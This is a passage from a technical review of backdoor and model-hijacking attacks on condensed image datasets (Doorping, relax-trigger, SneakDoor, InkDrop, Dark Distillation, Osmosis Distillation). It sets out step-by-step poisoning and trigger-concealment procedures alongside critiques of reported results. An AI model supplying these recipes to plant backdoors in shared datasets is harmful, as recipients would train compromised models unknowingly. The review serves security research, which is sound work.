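The main experiments used four datasets (Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, STL10 and SVHN), two condensation methods (the 2018 method and gradient matching) and the two networks already mentioned. Liu and colleagues ran every combination ten times, with ten images per class in each condensed dataset. The table gives the average attack success rate for the naive attack, then for Doorping.

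| Method and network | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 method, AlexNet | 0.103 / 1.000 | 0.692 / 0.999 | 0.123 / 0.999 | 0.797 / 0.970 |
| 2018 method, ConvNet | 0.126 / 1.000 | 0.105 / 1.000 | 0.136 / 1.000 | 0.712 / 1.000 |
| Gradient matching, AlexNet | 0.118 / 1.000 | 0.133 / 1.000 | 0.098 / 0.811 | 0.333 / 0.693 |
| Gradient matching, ConvNet | 0.102 / 1.000 | 0.113 / 1.000 | 0.093 / 0.981 | 0.430 / 1.000 |

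Doorping scored above 0.95 in 14 of the 16 combinations. The two lower scores, 0.811 and 0.693, both came from gradient matching with AlexNet and varied a lot between runs (standard deviations of 0.146 and 0.177). Liu and colleagues suggest that the triggers needed more rounds of optimisation. Altering a larger share of the original data raised both scores to 1.000, so these cases don't show a lasting obstacle.

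Doorping barely changed ordinary accuracy. For CIFAR-10 with the 2018 method and AlexNet, accuracy was 0.649 without an attack and 0.635 with Doorping. Doorping also worked on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with success rates above 0.900 in every combination. The naive attack's highest success rate on that dataset was 0.128.

Some of the models were too inaccurate to use. With gradient matching and ConvNet, the SVHN model with a perfect attack success rate classified only 20% of ordinary digits correctly. The CIFAR-10 model reached 30.8% accuracy, well below the 44.9% that Zhao and colleagues had reported for gradient matching with the same number of images. A backdoor in such a model is not much of a threat, because the recipient would reject the dataset for the model's low accuracy alone.

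The results for larger condensed datasets are more worrying for that reason. With 50 images per class, gradient matching and AlexNet gave 73.5% accuracy on SVHN and an attack success rate of 0.979. The attack success rate at that size was at least 0.97 for every combination except one on STL10, at 0.861. With one image per class, Doorping failed against gradient matching, with success rates between 0.091 and 0.284, but still worked almost perfectly against the 2018 method. Under gradient matching, one image apparently can't both represent a whole class and carry a trigger. A recipient who asks for a larger set to get better accuracy may therefore also make the attack more likely to succeed.

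The attacker also needs plenty of original data, which is no obstacle for a provider, who has all of it. When Liu and colleagues condensed only 20% of the original data, almost every combination started from a much lower success rate, and one on STL10 reached just 0.235.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their two condensation methods works with networks that use batch normalisation, a very common component that stabilises training, and that the 2018 method has trouble with large datasets. They did not test Doorping on the later methods for large image sets, which use a pretrained classifier and soft labels. A provider who supplies that classifier and its labels has more ways to influence the downstream model, so there is little reason to expect those methods to be safer, but these experiments don't show whether they are.

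### What happens when the recipient uses a different network

In the experiments above, the recipient trained the same type of network that the provider had used for condensation. Real recipients may choose a different type, so Liu and colleagues also trained other networks, including the deeper image classifier VGG11, on the Doorping datasets.

When the provider used gradient matching with ConvNet, the backdoor transferred to AlexNet and VGG11 with a success rate of 1.000 on all four datasets, and clean test accuracy was about as good as with ConvNet itself, or better. Transfer was much worse when the provider used AlexNet and the recipient trained ConvNet, with success rates between 0.017 and 0.321. On Fashion-MNIST, that ConvNet still classified 68.1% of ordinary pictures correctly but gave the target label to only 23.5% of triggered ones, so the useful content transferred far better than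 the backdoor. VGG11 models trained on the datasets condensed with AlexNet had success rates of 0.349 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.000 for the other three.

The results for the 2018 method are hard to use. Many of the mismatched networks had a clean test accuracy of around 0.1, which is what a model gets on ten classes if it gives every picture the same label. The attack success rate of such a model is 1.000 if that label is the target class and 0 otherwise. Several results have this pattern. For example, AlexNet trained on an STL10 set that the provider had condensed with ConvNet had a success rate of 1.000 and a clean test accuracy of 0.120. This result is almost no evidence about the backdoor, because the second network had learned nothing from the condensed dataset.

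Liu and colleagues think the two methods differ because the 2018 method fits its images to one network, while gradient matching preserves more of the original data's distribution, including the trigger. That would explain why gradient matching transfers better overall, but not why it transferred so well from ConvNet and so poorly from AlexNet to ConvNet. A recipient might escape a backdoor by training an unexpected type of network, but could not count on it. Later attackers have also stopped assuming that they know the recipient's network, as Yang and colleagues explicitly say of their *SNEAKDOOR* attack.

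### A theory of which triggers survive

Doorping finds a trigger by trial and adjustment, with no explanation of which triggers will survive condensation. Chung and colleagues criticize it for this and for being slow. However, Liu and colleagues report about 15 seconds per round in one CIFAR-10 setting, or 100 minutes for 400 rounds, which would hardly deter an attacker. Chung and colleagues instead start from a condensation method that is easier to analyse.

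The method is called kernel inducing points, or KIP. A kernel is a formula that scores how similar two inputs are. A kernel model labels a new image by combining the labels of its training images, with weights that depend on these similarity scores. No gradual training is necessary, because the best weights come from a single equation. For a condensed dataset with images $X_S$ and labels $Y_S$, the model's prediction for an image $x$ is

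$$f_S(x) = k(x,X_S)\,\big[k(X_S,X_S) + N_S\lambda I\big]^{-1}\,Y_S$$

where $k$ is the kernel, $N_S$ is the number of synthetic images and $\lambda$ is a constant that discourages extreme weights. KIP adjusts the synthetic images until this model makes small errors on the original data. The formula replaces the inner level of training, so the two-level problem becomes an ordinary one-level problem. Chung and colleagues used a kernel that approximates the behaviour of a three-layer neural network.

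Their poisoned original has $N_A$ ordinary samples and $N_B$ triggered ones. They want the downstream model to make few errors on either kind, where an "error" on a triggered input means failing to give the target label. They show that

$$\text{error on new inputs} \;\le\; \frac{N_A+N_B}{N}\,\big(\text{conflict loss} + \text{projection loss}\big) + \text{generalization gap}$$

where $N$ is the number of samples of the kind in question.

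The conflict loss is the error a model would make on the poisoned original dataset after training on all of it. If the trigger is so faint that a triggered dog looks just like an ordinary dog, some samples label the picture "dog" and others label it "airplane", and no model can get both right. Condensation does not cause this conflict. A good trigger avoids it by making triggered inputs easy to distinguish from ordinary ones.

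The projection loss measures how far even the best possible condensed dataset falls short of reproducing the model trained on the full dataset. Chung and colleagues compare it to the meaning lost when someone summarises a 10,000-word article in 100 words. This loss is smaller for a trigger that fits in easily with the rest of the data.

The generalization gap is the difference between the error on the samples in the dataset and the error on new inputs of the same kind. They bound it by

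$$2\hat{\mathfrak{R}} + 3L\Gamma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}$ measures how flexible the models are, $L$ limits how quickly the loss can change, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The important term is $\Gamma$, the largest distance between any two triggered inputs. If all triggered inputs look alike, $\Gamma$ is small, and a model that has learned the trigger from a few examples will recognise it in new ones.

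The bound is much weaker for the backdoor than for ordinary accuracy when triggered samples are rare. With 50,000 ordinary samples and 500 triggered ones, the factor multiplying the first two losses is 1.01 for ordinary inputs and 101 for triggered inputs. The bound is only an upper limit, so a large value doesn't mean the attack will fail. The theory is more useful for designing triggers than for predicting success rates.

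### Two attacks from the theory

The first attack, simple-trigger, reduces only the generalization gap. It enlarges a white square, which hides more of each photograph and so makes the triggered inputs more alike. With 100 condensed CIFAR-10 images, the attack success rate rose from 65.7% for a two-by-two square to 90.6% for four-by-four, 98.3% for eight-by-eight and 100% for a square that covered the whole image. Clean test accuracy stayed between 41.5% and 41.8%, compared with 42.6% without an attack. Larger triggers therefore caused almost no loss of accuracy, unlike in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

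The 100% is less impressive than it sounds, because at that size every triggered input is the same blank white picture, which a model can easily learn to call an airplane. An attacker who can replace the entire input could get the same label without a backdoor by submitting a photograph of a real airplane.

The 65.7% success rate for the smallest square means that a plain patch survived condensation. But Chung and colleagues measured it on the same kernel model that KIP had optimised the images for. When they trained a ResNet, a common type of neural network, on a condensed dataset of the same kind, the success rate was 14.0%. They also don't state what share of the samples carried the trigger, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, who used 1%. The results do show that how well a crude trigger survives depends on both the condensation method and the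 model that the recipient trains.

The second attack, relax-trigger, blends a pattern into the whole image at 30% opacity. The photograph remains visible, so triggered inputs still differ. If a pixel has brightness 0.2 in one photograph and 0.8 in another, blending in 30% white changes these to 0.44 and 0.86. The difference shrinks from 0.6 to 0.42, or 70% of what it was. (The paper says distances fall to 30%, which doesn't follow from its own blending formula.) The generalization gap therefore stays fairly large, and the attack has to do better on the other two losses.

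It does so by optimising the pattern, and a shortcut keeps this cheap. Finding the pattern with the lowest projection loss would normally mean condensing the data again after every change. Chung and colleagues instead condense the clean original once, and keep that condensed dataset fixed while they adjust the pattern. They look for a pattern $P$ that minimises

$$\text{projection bound}(P, S_A) + \rho \times \text{conflict loss}(P)$$

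where $S_A$ is the condensed clean dataset and $\rho$ sets the balance between the two terms. The result is a trigger that a model can distinguish easily and that requires little change to the condensed dataset. That second property also protects ordinary accuracy.

A comparison with training on the full poisoned dataset shows how much condensation weakens each trigger. Both triggers in the table cover the whole image at 30% opacity. The GTSRB dataset contains traffic signs in 43 classes, and the condensed datasets have ten images per class.

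| Dataset | Trigger | Attack success, full poisoned dataset (%) | Attack success, condensed dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain white | 95.5 | 75.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Optimised pattern | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| GTSRB | Plain white | 99.4 | 62.7 |
| GTSRB | Optimised pattern | 99.8 | 95.3 |

The comparison is imperfect because Chung and colleagues trained a ConvNet on the full data and a kernel model on the condensed data. Still, both triggers worked well without condensation, and only the optimised one worked nearly as well after it. This is probably the best evidence that a trigger designed with condensation in mind can avoid the weakening that affects crude ones.

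Chung and colleagues also ran Doorping. On CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, its success rate averaged 80%, with a standard deviation of 40 points, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported at least 99.9% in all four of their CIFAR-10 combinations at that size. Eight complete successes and two complete failures would give exactly that mean and deviation, and the other Doorping results in Chung and colleagues' paper fit the same all-or-nothing pattern. Doorping may thus be less reliable than it first appeared, but a dishonest provider could train a test model on each condensed dataset and send only one that worked.

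Relax-trigger also changes who might be able to attack, because the attacker finishes the pattern before the poisoned data is condensed, and condensation can then run as usual. Doorping needs someone inside the condensation process, but relax-trigger needs only enough data to optimise the pattern and a way to add triggered samples to the original dataset. A contributor with similar data of their own might manage this, but the experiments did not include a contributor who lacked the full original dataset, so it remains only a possibility.

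For such an attack to work, the trigger would have to survive a condensation method that the attacker had not chosen. Chung and colleagues tested their triggers with two methods other than KIP. With distribution matching, the triggers succeeded about 76% to 77% of the time, and the optimised pattern did no better than the plain white one. With FRePo, which matches the performance of trained networks, both triggers succeeded between 81% and 84% of the time, with clean test accuracies of 60.3% and 68.3%. The attacks therefore still work with other methods, but the advantage from optimising against KIP may not carry over.

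The evidence on transfer to other networks is mixed, and some of it looks wrong. A ResNet trained on the relax-trigger version of CIFAR-10 had an attack success rate of 42.1% with 100 images and 90.9% with 500. This agrees with the finding that larger condensed datasets carry backdoors better, although ordinary accuracy was only 26.3% and 34.0%. Chung and colleagues also report that a three-layer convolutional network reached 93% to 96% ordinary accuracy after training on 500 condensed images, but in another of their experiments a network of that kind reached only about 70% after training on the full dataset. The higher figures may come from testing on the training images, which Chung and colleagues acknowledge doing in a different experiment, and the attack success rates reported with them deserve little weight.

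Larger images are also a problem for these attacks. Chung and colleagues tested both attacks on ten ImageNet classes at 128 by 128 pixels, and every attack had a 100% success rate. But the models classified only 15% to 17% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. KIP can therefore carry a trigger at this size, but a recipient would reject a dataset that produced such inaccurate models.

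A pattern spread over the whole image at 30% opacity is also likely to be visible to anyone who looks at the triggered input. Yang and colleagues write in *InkDrop* that condensation may weaken or remove a subtle trigger, while a stronger one tends to leave visible marks.

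## How the manipulation is made hard to see

A provider who plants a backdoor may have to hide it both in the condensed dataset, which a recipient might inspect, and in the triggered inputs that someone later submits to the finished model. Hiding it in one doesn't hide it in the other. For example, condensation may blur a white square until nobody would spot it in the synthetic images, but the square is still plainly visible in every photograph the attacker submits.

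SneakDoor and InkDrop are attempts to hide both. Yang and colleagues presented SneakDoor at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, and a team with some of the same members designed InkDrop. Neither paper compares the two attacks.

### A small change fitted to each image

Both attacks exploit errors that a model already makes. If a model often mistakes cats for dogs, a slight change to a photograph of a cat may be enough to make it answer "dog", and a slight change is hard to see.

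1. Condense the clean original, train a stand-in for the recipient's model on the result, and count the stand-in's mistakes on the original. Pick the most frequent confusion. If that is cats labelled as dogs, "cat" becomes the source class and "dog" the target class.
2. Train a second network, the generator, to produce a small change for each cat photograph that makes the stand-in label it a dog.
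3. Apply these changes, relabel the changed cats as dogs, and mix some of them in with the real dogs.
4. Condense the dog class again from this mixture, with the ordinary objective.

The changed version of an image $x$ is

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha\,G_\phi(x), \qquad \|G_\phi(x)\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

where $G_\phi$ is the generator, $\varepsilon$ caps its output at every pixel, and $\alpha$ scales that output down. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, no pixel can move by more than 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 stays between 0.425 and 0.575. Each photograph gets its own pattern, which leaves no single patch to look for.

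InkDrop follows the same plan, but the attacker chooses the target class $\tau$ first. The program then looks for the source class that is easiest to push towards it:

$$o^* = \arg\min_{o \neq \tau}\big(\mathcal{I}_{o\to\tau} - \lambda\,\pi_{o\to\tau}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{I}_{o\to\tau}$ measures how much the stand-in's predictions for class $o$ differ from its typical predictions for the target class, $\pi_{o\to\tau}$ is the share of class $o$ that it already misclassifies as the target, and $\lambda$ balances the two. From the chosen class, the attack uses only the images that the stand-in scores highest for the target class. The generator is trained to move each changed image's features and predicted probabilities towards those of the target class, while keeping the change small and the image similar to the original according to a network that approximates human perception.

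Neither attack alters the condensation algorithm. The attacker tampers only with the records that go into it, and finishes before the final condensation starts. Someone who read the provider's condensation code, or checked that it had run correctly, would find nothing wrong, so a proof that covers only the computation would miss the tampering. Both attacks also damage only one class of the output. In a ten-class dataset with 50 images per class, 450 of the 500 images come from clean records, as they would with an honest provider.

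Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SneakDoor's reliance on natural confusion may make it less effective when the attacker wants a particular misclassification, such as a stop sign classified as a 60 mph speed limit sign. InkDrop is more flexible because it accepts any target class. With three randomly chosen targets on each of four datasets, its success rates ranged from 0.913 to 1.000. But it still selects the source class by how easily the stand-in confuses that class with the target.

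### Success rates and transfer to other networks

The main SneakDoor experiments used 50 images per class, five datasets and four condensation methods: gradient matching, distribution matching, and two refinements of distribution matching (IDM and DAM). When the recipient trained the same ConvNet the provider had used, the attack success rate was between 0.973 and 1.000 in all 20 combinations. Yang and colleagues report no accuracy for untampered datasets, but the naive attack, whose backdoor failed throughout, is a rough baseline. SneakDoor's clean test accuracy was never more than 0.023 below the naive attack's.

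SneakDoor also worked on ImageNette, a ten-class set of larger photographs (224 by 224 pixels), with success rates of 0.981 and 0.943 under the two methods tried. The attack was slightly less reliable on smaller condensed datasets. With ten images per class on STL10, its success rate was between 0.874 and 0.978.

Results were less consistent when the recipient used a different network. The table shows attack success rates for CIFAR-10 datasets that the provider condensed with ConvNet. AlexNetBN is AlexNet with batch normalisation.

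| Recipient's network | Distribution matching | Gradient matching | IDM | DAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 0.989 | 0.996 | 0.975 | 0.979 |
| VGG11 | 0.971 | 0.865 | 0.719 | 0.929 |
| AlexNetBN | 0.942 | 0.000 | 0.539 | 0.902 |
| ResNet18 | 0.959 | 0.534 | 0.766 | 0.857 |

Across three datasets, 14 of the 36 tests with a different network had a success rate below 0.9, and eight of those involved gradient matching. Yang and colleagues attribute the low rates to the poor quality of the datasets that gradient matching produces. That may be part of the reason, but IDM gave the most accurate models on CIFAR-10 and still had success rates as low as 0.539. The AlexNetBN model's rate of exactly zero is also odd, because the stand-in often confused these two classes without any trigger. It suggests that the model had almost stopped predicting the target class.

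When the provider condensed with AlexNetBN instead, gradient matching failed. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was 0.222 and the attack success rate was 0.003. This fits Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that gradient matching does not work with batch normalisation.

InkDrop's reported results look stronger. Across five datasets, two provider networks and three condensation methods, which did not include gradient matching, its success rate was never below 0.906. In 72 further tests with a different recipient network, it was never below 0.966. However, InkDrop sometimes reduced accuracy more than the naive attack did. On Fashion-MNIST with IDM and ConvNet, its model reached an accuracy of 0.842, compared with 0.887 for the naive attack.

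### Which images count towards success

Liu and colleagues measured success on test photographs of every class. SneakDoor's generator learns to change images of only one class, and its success rates seem to be measured on that class alone. Yang and colleagues do not state this explicitly, but many of their rates are exact multiples of 1/1000 for CIFAR-10, 1/800 for STL10 and 1/50 for Tiny-ImageNet, and these datasets have 1,000, 800 and 50 test images per class, respectively.

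This makes a large difference. Suppose a model labels 989 of 1,000 triggered cats as dogs. It also labels 900 of 1,000 real dogs correctly, and it mistakes 200 of the other 8,000 photographs for dogs. The success rate is 0.989 if only cats count, but over all 10,000 photographs it is

$$\frac{989 + 900 + 200}{10{,}000} \approx 0.21$$

The naive attack scored between 0.086 and 0.122 on the ten-class datasets, about what a model with no backdoor would score on a mix of all the classes. So the same tables may compare SneakDoor's results on one class with older attacks' results on all classes. This difference would not matter to an attacker who needs only cats to pass as dogs, but an attacker who wants any input to pass as a dog gets much less from SneakDoor than from Doorping.

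Another doubt about InkDrop is that Yang and colleagues may have measured its success on training images, possibly the ones the attack had selected as easiest to push over the boundary. The reported success rates move in steps of 1/30 on STL10 and Tiny-ImageNet, 1/300 on CIFAR-10 and 1/360 on Fashion-MNIST. Those denominators are all 6% of the number of *training* images per class (500, 500, 5,000 and 6,000), but as shares of the test images per class they would range from about 4% to 60%. This is an inference from rounding and could be wrong. Even on a fair sample, 30 successes out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.9.

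Neither paper reports an obvious control, which is to show the changed photographs to a model trained on a clean condensed dataset. The generator learns to fool a stand-in model that has no backdoor, and changes that fool one model often fool others. Some of the measured success might therefore occur even if the recipient's condensed dataset were clean.

There is some indirect evidence for SneakDoor. On STL10, raising the poisoning ratio from 0.10 to 0.50 increased attack success under DAM from 0.507 to 0.992, so the poisoned records clearly mattered there. Under plain distribution matching, success was already 0.881 at the lowest ratio and rose only to 0.973, which makes the backdoor's contribution much less clear.

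### Conflicting results for Doorping

The SneakDoor and InkDrop papers both use Doorping as a baseline, but their results for it conflict in one setting. On Tiny-ImageNet with IDM and ConvNet, Doorping's attack success rate is 0.089 in the SneakDoor paper and 1.000 in the InkDrop paper, while its clean test accuracy is 0.512 in both.

The papers share 15 Doorping results for ConvNet, and 14 of them agree to three decimal places on both accuracy and success. The other result agrees closely on accuracy but differs greatly on success, which would be unlikely if the experiments were separate. So the two teams probably used the same runs, and one of the conflicting numbers is probably a mistake, though neither paper shows which.

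If Doorping's success rate is 0.089, SneakDoor easily beats it in this setting. If it is 1.000, the two attacks have the same success rate and nearly the same accuracy (0.517 for SneakDoor), and Doorping is slightly more accurate than InkDrop (0.500). The conflicting figures don't affect the new attacks' own results, but they weaken the claim that the new attacks are more reliable than Doorping.

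Other baseline results also warrant caution. Yang and colleagues give Doorping a success rate of 0.227 on STL10 with gradient matching and ConvNet, whereas Liu and colleagues reported at least 0.861 for every combination with the same number of images per class. Doorping also scored 1.000 under distribution matching, IDM and DAM on all five datasets when the provider condensed with AlexNetBN, so its failures seem to depend on the network. In the text of the InkDrop paper, Yang and colleagues cite a success rate of 0.0964 for relax-trigger on STL10, but that figure belongs to simple-trigger. Their table lists 0.9996 for relax-trigger.

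With ConvNet, relax-trigger succeeded more than 94% of the time in nearly every setting that the SneakDoor paper reports, so the case for the newer attacks depends mostly on whether they are harder to see.

### How similar the triggered images look

Yang and colleagues compare each triggered photograph with its unaltered version. One measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. It is 1 for identical images and near 0 for images with no structure in common. Another is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

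$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{(\text{largest possible pixel value})^2}{\text{mean squared difference}}$$

Higher values mean a smaller change. They also report a version of the Inception Score, which depends on how confidently a classifier recognises the image, and treat low values as a sign of stealth. This is a strange test of concealment, because a well-hidden trigger should leave a photograph as recognisable as before.

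On CIFAR-10 with distribution matching, SneakDoor clearly outscored Doorping, with a PSNR of 73.9 against 59.9 and an SSIM of 0.61 against 0.08. Simple-trigger, however, had a higher SSIM than SneakDoor on CIFAR-10 under two of the four methods.

The PSNR values can't be right. For pixels between 0 and 1, a PSNR of 73.9 would mean a typical change of 0.0002, about a twentieth of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. The SSIM would then be almost exactly 1. The calculation probably used 255 as the largest pixel value for images on a scale from 0 to 1, which adds 48 decibels. Without those, SneakDoor's PSNR would be about 26, which means a typical change of 5% of the brightness range. This explanation also fits the attack's design, since the corrected change at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on STL10 is 2.0%, just under the maximum of 2.5%. The correction doesn't alter the ranking of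 the attacks, but "imperceptible" seems too strong for a 5% change.

Less visible changes are also less effective. The table shows SneakDoor's attack success rate on STL10, followed by its SSIM.

| Limit $\varepsilon$ | Distribution matching | Gradient matching | IDM | DAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.776 / 0.95 | 0.613 / 0.76 | 0.540 / 0.79 | 0.679 / 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.933 / 0.88 | 0.783 / 0.53 | 0.791 / 0.79 | 0.872 / 0.89 |
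| 0.3 | 0.973 / 0.80 | 0.998 / 0.56 | 0.979 / 0.81 | 0.992 / 0.82 |

At the smallest limit, two of the four methods leave the photographs nearly unchanged, but the trigger then fails between a fifth and a third of the time. An attacker who can try repeatedly might accept that failure rate.

The choice of classes also affects concealment. When Yang and colleagues picked an arbitrary pair of classes instead of the most confusable one, the success rate was still 0.995, but structural similarity (SSIM) fell from 0.66 to 0.13 and accuracy fell from 0.626 to 0.591.

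InkDrop's complete version had an SSIM of just 0.13 on STL10, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its triggers are invisible. The same PSNR correction implies a typical change of about 14% of the brightness range. Yang and colleagues say the sample pictures in the paper look much better than that, and describe the changes as subtle. Neither team tested whether human viewers notice the changes.

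All of these measurements concern triggered photographs. Neither paper measures how similar the poisoned condensed images are to clean ones, although both list this as a goal. The SneakDoor paper offers a theoretical argument about this similarity instead.

### A bound on the change to the condensed dataset

The argument uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which here is the distance between the average features of two datasets. Let $S_{\text{clean}}$ be the synthetic images that the provider would get by condensing the clean target class, and $S_{\text{poison}}$ those it gets from the mixture with altered images. Yang and colleagues claim that

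$$\text{MMD}(S_{\text{clean}}, S_{\text{poison}}) \;\le\; \frac{L_f^2\,\rho\,(\gamma\varepsilon + \delta)}{\lambda\,\mu_R}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $L_f$ limits how far an image's features can move for a given change in its pixels.
- $\rho$ is the share of altered images in the mixture. A poisoning ratio of 0.5 in the experiments adds one altered image for every two real ones, which makes $\rho$ one third here.
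- $\gamma$ equals $L_f\alpha$, so $\gamma\varepsilon$ is the furthest that the generator's change can move an image's features.
- $\delta$ describes how far apart the two classes are. For each source-class image, take the distance to the nearest target-class image in feature space; $\delta$ is the largest of these distances.
- $\lambda$ is the weight of an extra penalty term in the condensation objective, and $\mu_R$ is the least amount by which that penalty curves.

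An altered cat lies within $\gamma\varepsilon$ of the original cat, which lies within $\delta$ of some dog, so the altered cat is within $\gamma\varepsilon + \delta$ of a dog. Only a share $\rho$ of the mixture is altered, so the average moves by at most $\rho(\gamma\varepsilon + \delta)$. The penalty then limits how much the condensed images can change as a result.

The second step doesn't follow, because every member of a group can be close to some member of a class while the group's average is far from the class average. Suppose there is a single feature, with half the dogs at 0, half at 10, and all the altered cats at 10. Every altered cat coincides with a dog, so its distance to the nearest dog is zero, but the dogs average 5 and the altered cats average 10.

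The theorem also requires a penalty that curves by at least $\mu_R$ everywhere, but the standard distribution-matching objective has no penalty. As the penalty's weight $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the bound grows without limit. Yang and colleagues never calculate the bound for a real dataset, so we don't know whether it is small enough to be informative. It may also depend very little on how subtle the trigger is. With made-up values of $L_f = 10$, $\alpha = 0.25$, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\delta = 5$, the trigger contributes 0.75 to the bracketed part of the bound, while the gap between the classes contributes 5.

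Even a valid, small bound would not prove that the change is undetectable, because it would limit only the difference between two averages, and datasets with the same average can differ in many other ways. If the backdoor works, the datasets must differ somehow, because the downstream model has to learn the backdoor from the condensed images. The more basic problem for the recipient is that, without $S_{\text{clean}}$ for comparison, even a large discrepancy could go unnoticed.

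### How much of the original the attacker must alter

SneakDoor needs many altered records. Its best results on STL10 used a poisoning ratio of 0.5, or 250 altered images added to a target class of 500. At a ratio of 0.10, the success rate fell to between 0.507 and 0.881, depending on the method. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation for attackers with little control over the data. Most outside contributors could hardly add that many images unnoticed, but the requirement barely limits a provider who owns the original data, because nobody else needs to see the altered set.

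PulsePoison Backdoor, another concealment attack by Li, Zhu and Le, is designed for an attacker who contributes data. It adds a faint pulse-shaped noise pattern to the brightness of clean images and does not change the condensation process. Li and colleagues claim that the pattern survives condensation, looks harmless before and after it, and achieves high attack success with little loss of ordinary accuracy. If that holds when only a small number of records are altered, an honest provider could unknowingly pass on a well-hidden backdoor.

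## Tampering by third parties and hidden content other than backdoors

A third party can also add a backdoor to an honest provider's condensed dataset after it leaves the provider. Someone who breaks into a hosting account, or who downloads the file and uploads an altered copy elsewhere, has only the synthetic images and their labels. The attacks described so far need the original photographs, because they add a trigger to them. *Dark Distillation* instead uses the condensed dataset to make substitutes for the photographs.

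### Adding a backdoor without the original data

The attacker starts with an honest condensed dataset and does the following.

1. Train a network on it.
2. Take an image of random noise and adjust its pixels until the network confidently assigns it to a chosen class. Make five such images for every class.
3. Put a small patch in the bottom right corner of each of these images, and choose a target class.
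4. Adjust the condensed images so that a network trained on them gives the patched images the target label but otherwise learns much as before.

The images from step 2, called "conceptual archetypes", don't have to look like real photographs. They only need to produce similar features inside the network, so that a patch that works on them will also work on real images. In step 4, the attacker minimises

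$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|\Theta|}\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}\big\|\nabla_\theta \ell(S)-\nabla_\theta \ell(\hat S)\big\|^2$$

where $S$ is the honest condensed dataset, $\hat S$ is the altered one, $\Theta$ is the set of the network's parameters, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The second term is a form of gradient matching, with the honest condensed dataset in place of the original. The first term is the network's error on the patched images. As printed, that term does not contain the altered dataset at all, so it can affect $\hat S$ only through the network's training, and the formula alone does not show how.

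The experiments covered five original datasets and four condensation methods, with ten runs of each test. The table shows some results for a recipient who trained a ConvNet, the same network the attacker used, for 100 passes through the data. "Augmented gradient matching" is gradient matching with random crops, flips and similar changes.

| Original dataset | Condensation method | Images per class | Accuracy, honest set (%) | Accuracy, altered set (%) | Attack success (%) |
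|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient matching | 1 | 27.77 | 25.79 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient matching | 10 | 42.63 | 35.92 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trajectory matching | 10 | 51.65 | 37.81 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distribution matching | 50 | 54.19 | 35.26 | 99.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | Augmented gradient matching | 10 | 23.28 | 8.35 | 41.90 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Gradient matching | 50 | 97.74 | 89.31 | 100.00 |
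| Fashion-MNIST | Gradient matching | 50 | 79.40 | 69.49 | 99.51 |
| SVHN | Gradient matching | 1 | 30.64 | 29.47 | 100.00 |

The backdoor nearly always works, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. The loss reached 19 points for the most accurate CIFAR-10 set, although *Dark Distillation* describes the loss as minimal in one place and acceptable in another. The altered CIFAR-10 sets with 10 or 50 images per class all gave accuracies between 34.8% and 37.8%, while the unaltered versions ranged from 42.6% to 54.2%, so the attack removes most of the advantage of a better condensed dataset. A provider who plants the backdoor before condensation can lose far less accuracy, as happened with SneakDoor.

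A recipient would notice the drop in accuracy only if they knew what accuracy to expect. Getting 35% when the provider had advertised 54% should raise suspicion. But the untampered set behind that 54% gave only 35.5% when used to train AlexNet and 26.1% with ResNet-18, so a recipient using a different network from the provider's might blame the network.

The attack is also less dependable on other networks. With gradient matching and ten images per class on CIFAR-10, it succeeded every time on VGG11, 88% of the time on ResNet-18 and 41% on AlexNet, where the standard deviation was also 41 percentage points. When the attacker used AlexNet, VGG11 or VGG16 instead of ConvNet to alter the dataset, average success fell to between 18% and 77%. The paper still calls this "highly effective", but an attacker who knows these results would use ConvNet.

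The attack can be fast. For CIFAR-10 with one image per class, making 50 archetypes took 26.5 seconds and altering the dataset took 15 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. This total of 41.5 seconds excludes the training in step 1 and is for a dataset of only ten images. *Poisoned Distillation*, the later conference version by Yang, Yan and colleagues, gives the same figures and argues that users wouldn't notice such a short delay, though speed doesn't matter to an attacker who replaces a file on a website.

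The dishonest provider that Yang and colleagues assume for SneakDoor seems no less plausible than an interceptor. *Dark Distillation* calls an interceptor more plausible, on the grounds that owners are unlikely to compromise their own data. But an owner that plants a backdoor compromises only the copy it sends out, while its original data and its own models stay clean.

Allowing for third parties greatly increases the number of people who could tamper with a condensed dataset, since anyone who can download one could pass on an altered copy. This attack is easier to stop than one by the provider, because a recipient who gets a hash or signature directly from the provider can detect any later change to the file. The same check does not protect against a dishonest provider, who can sign a dataset that already contains a backdoor.

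### A second task hidden in the dataset

A backdoor makes a model give wrong answers, but a provider could also teach the model an extra skill. *Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) hides a second classification task in a condensed dataset, an attack known as model hijacking. For example, a recipient who wants a model that recognises the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10 gets one that can also read handwritten digits.

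The model still has only ten possible answers, so the attacker pairs each digit with an object class in advance. For example, if 3 is paired with "cat", the attacker uses the hidden skill by submitting a picture of a 3 and reading the answer "cat" as 3. There is no trigger, because the digit is the input. Shi and colleagues suggest two motives: the attacker gets free use of the recipient's computers, and the recipient may become legally responsible for a service it doesn't know it is running. To achieve either, the attacker needs access to the finished model.

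The attacker makes the dataset in four steps.

1. Train a network, the Transporter, that takes a photograph and a digit and produces a new image. This image should look like the photograph but have the digit's features.
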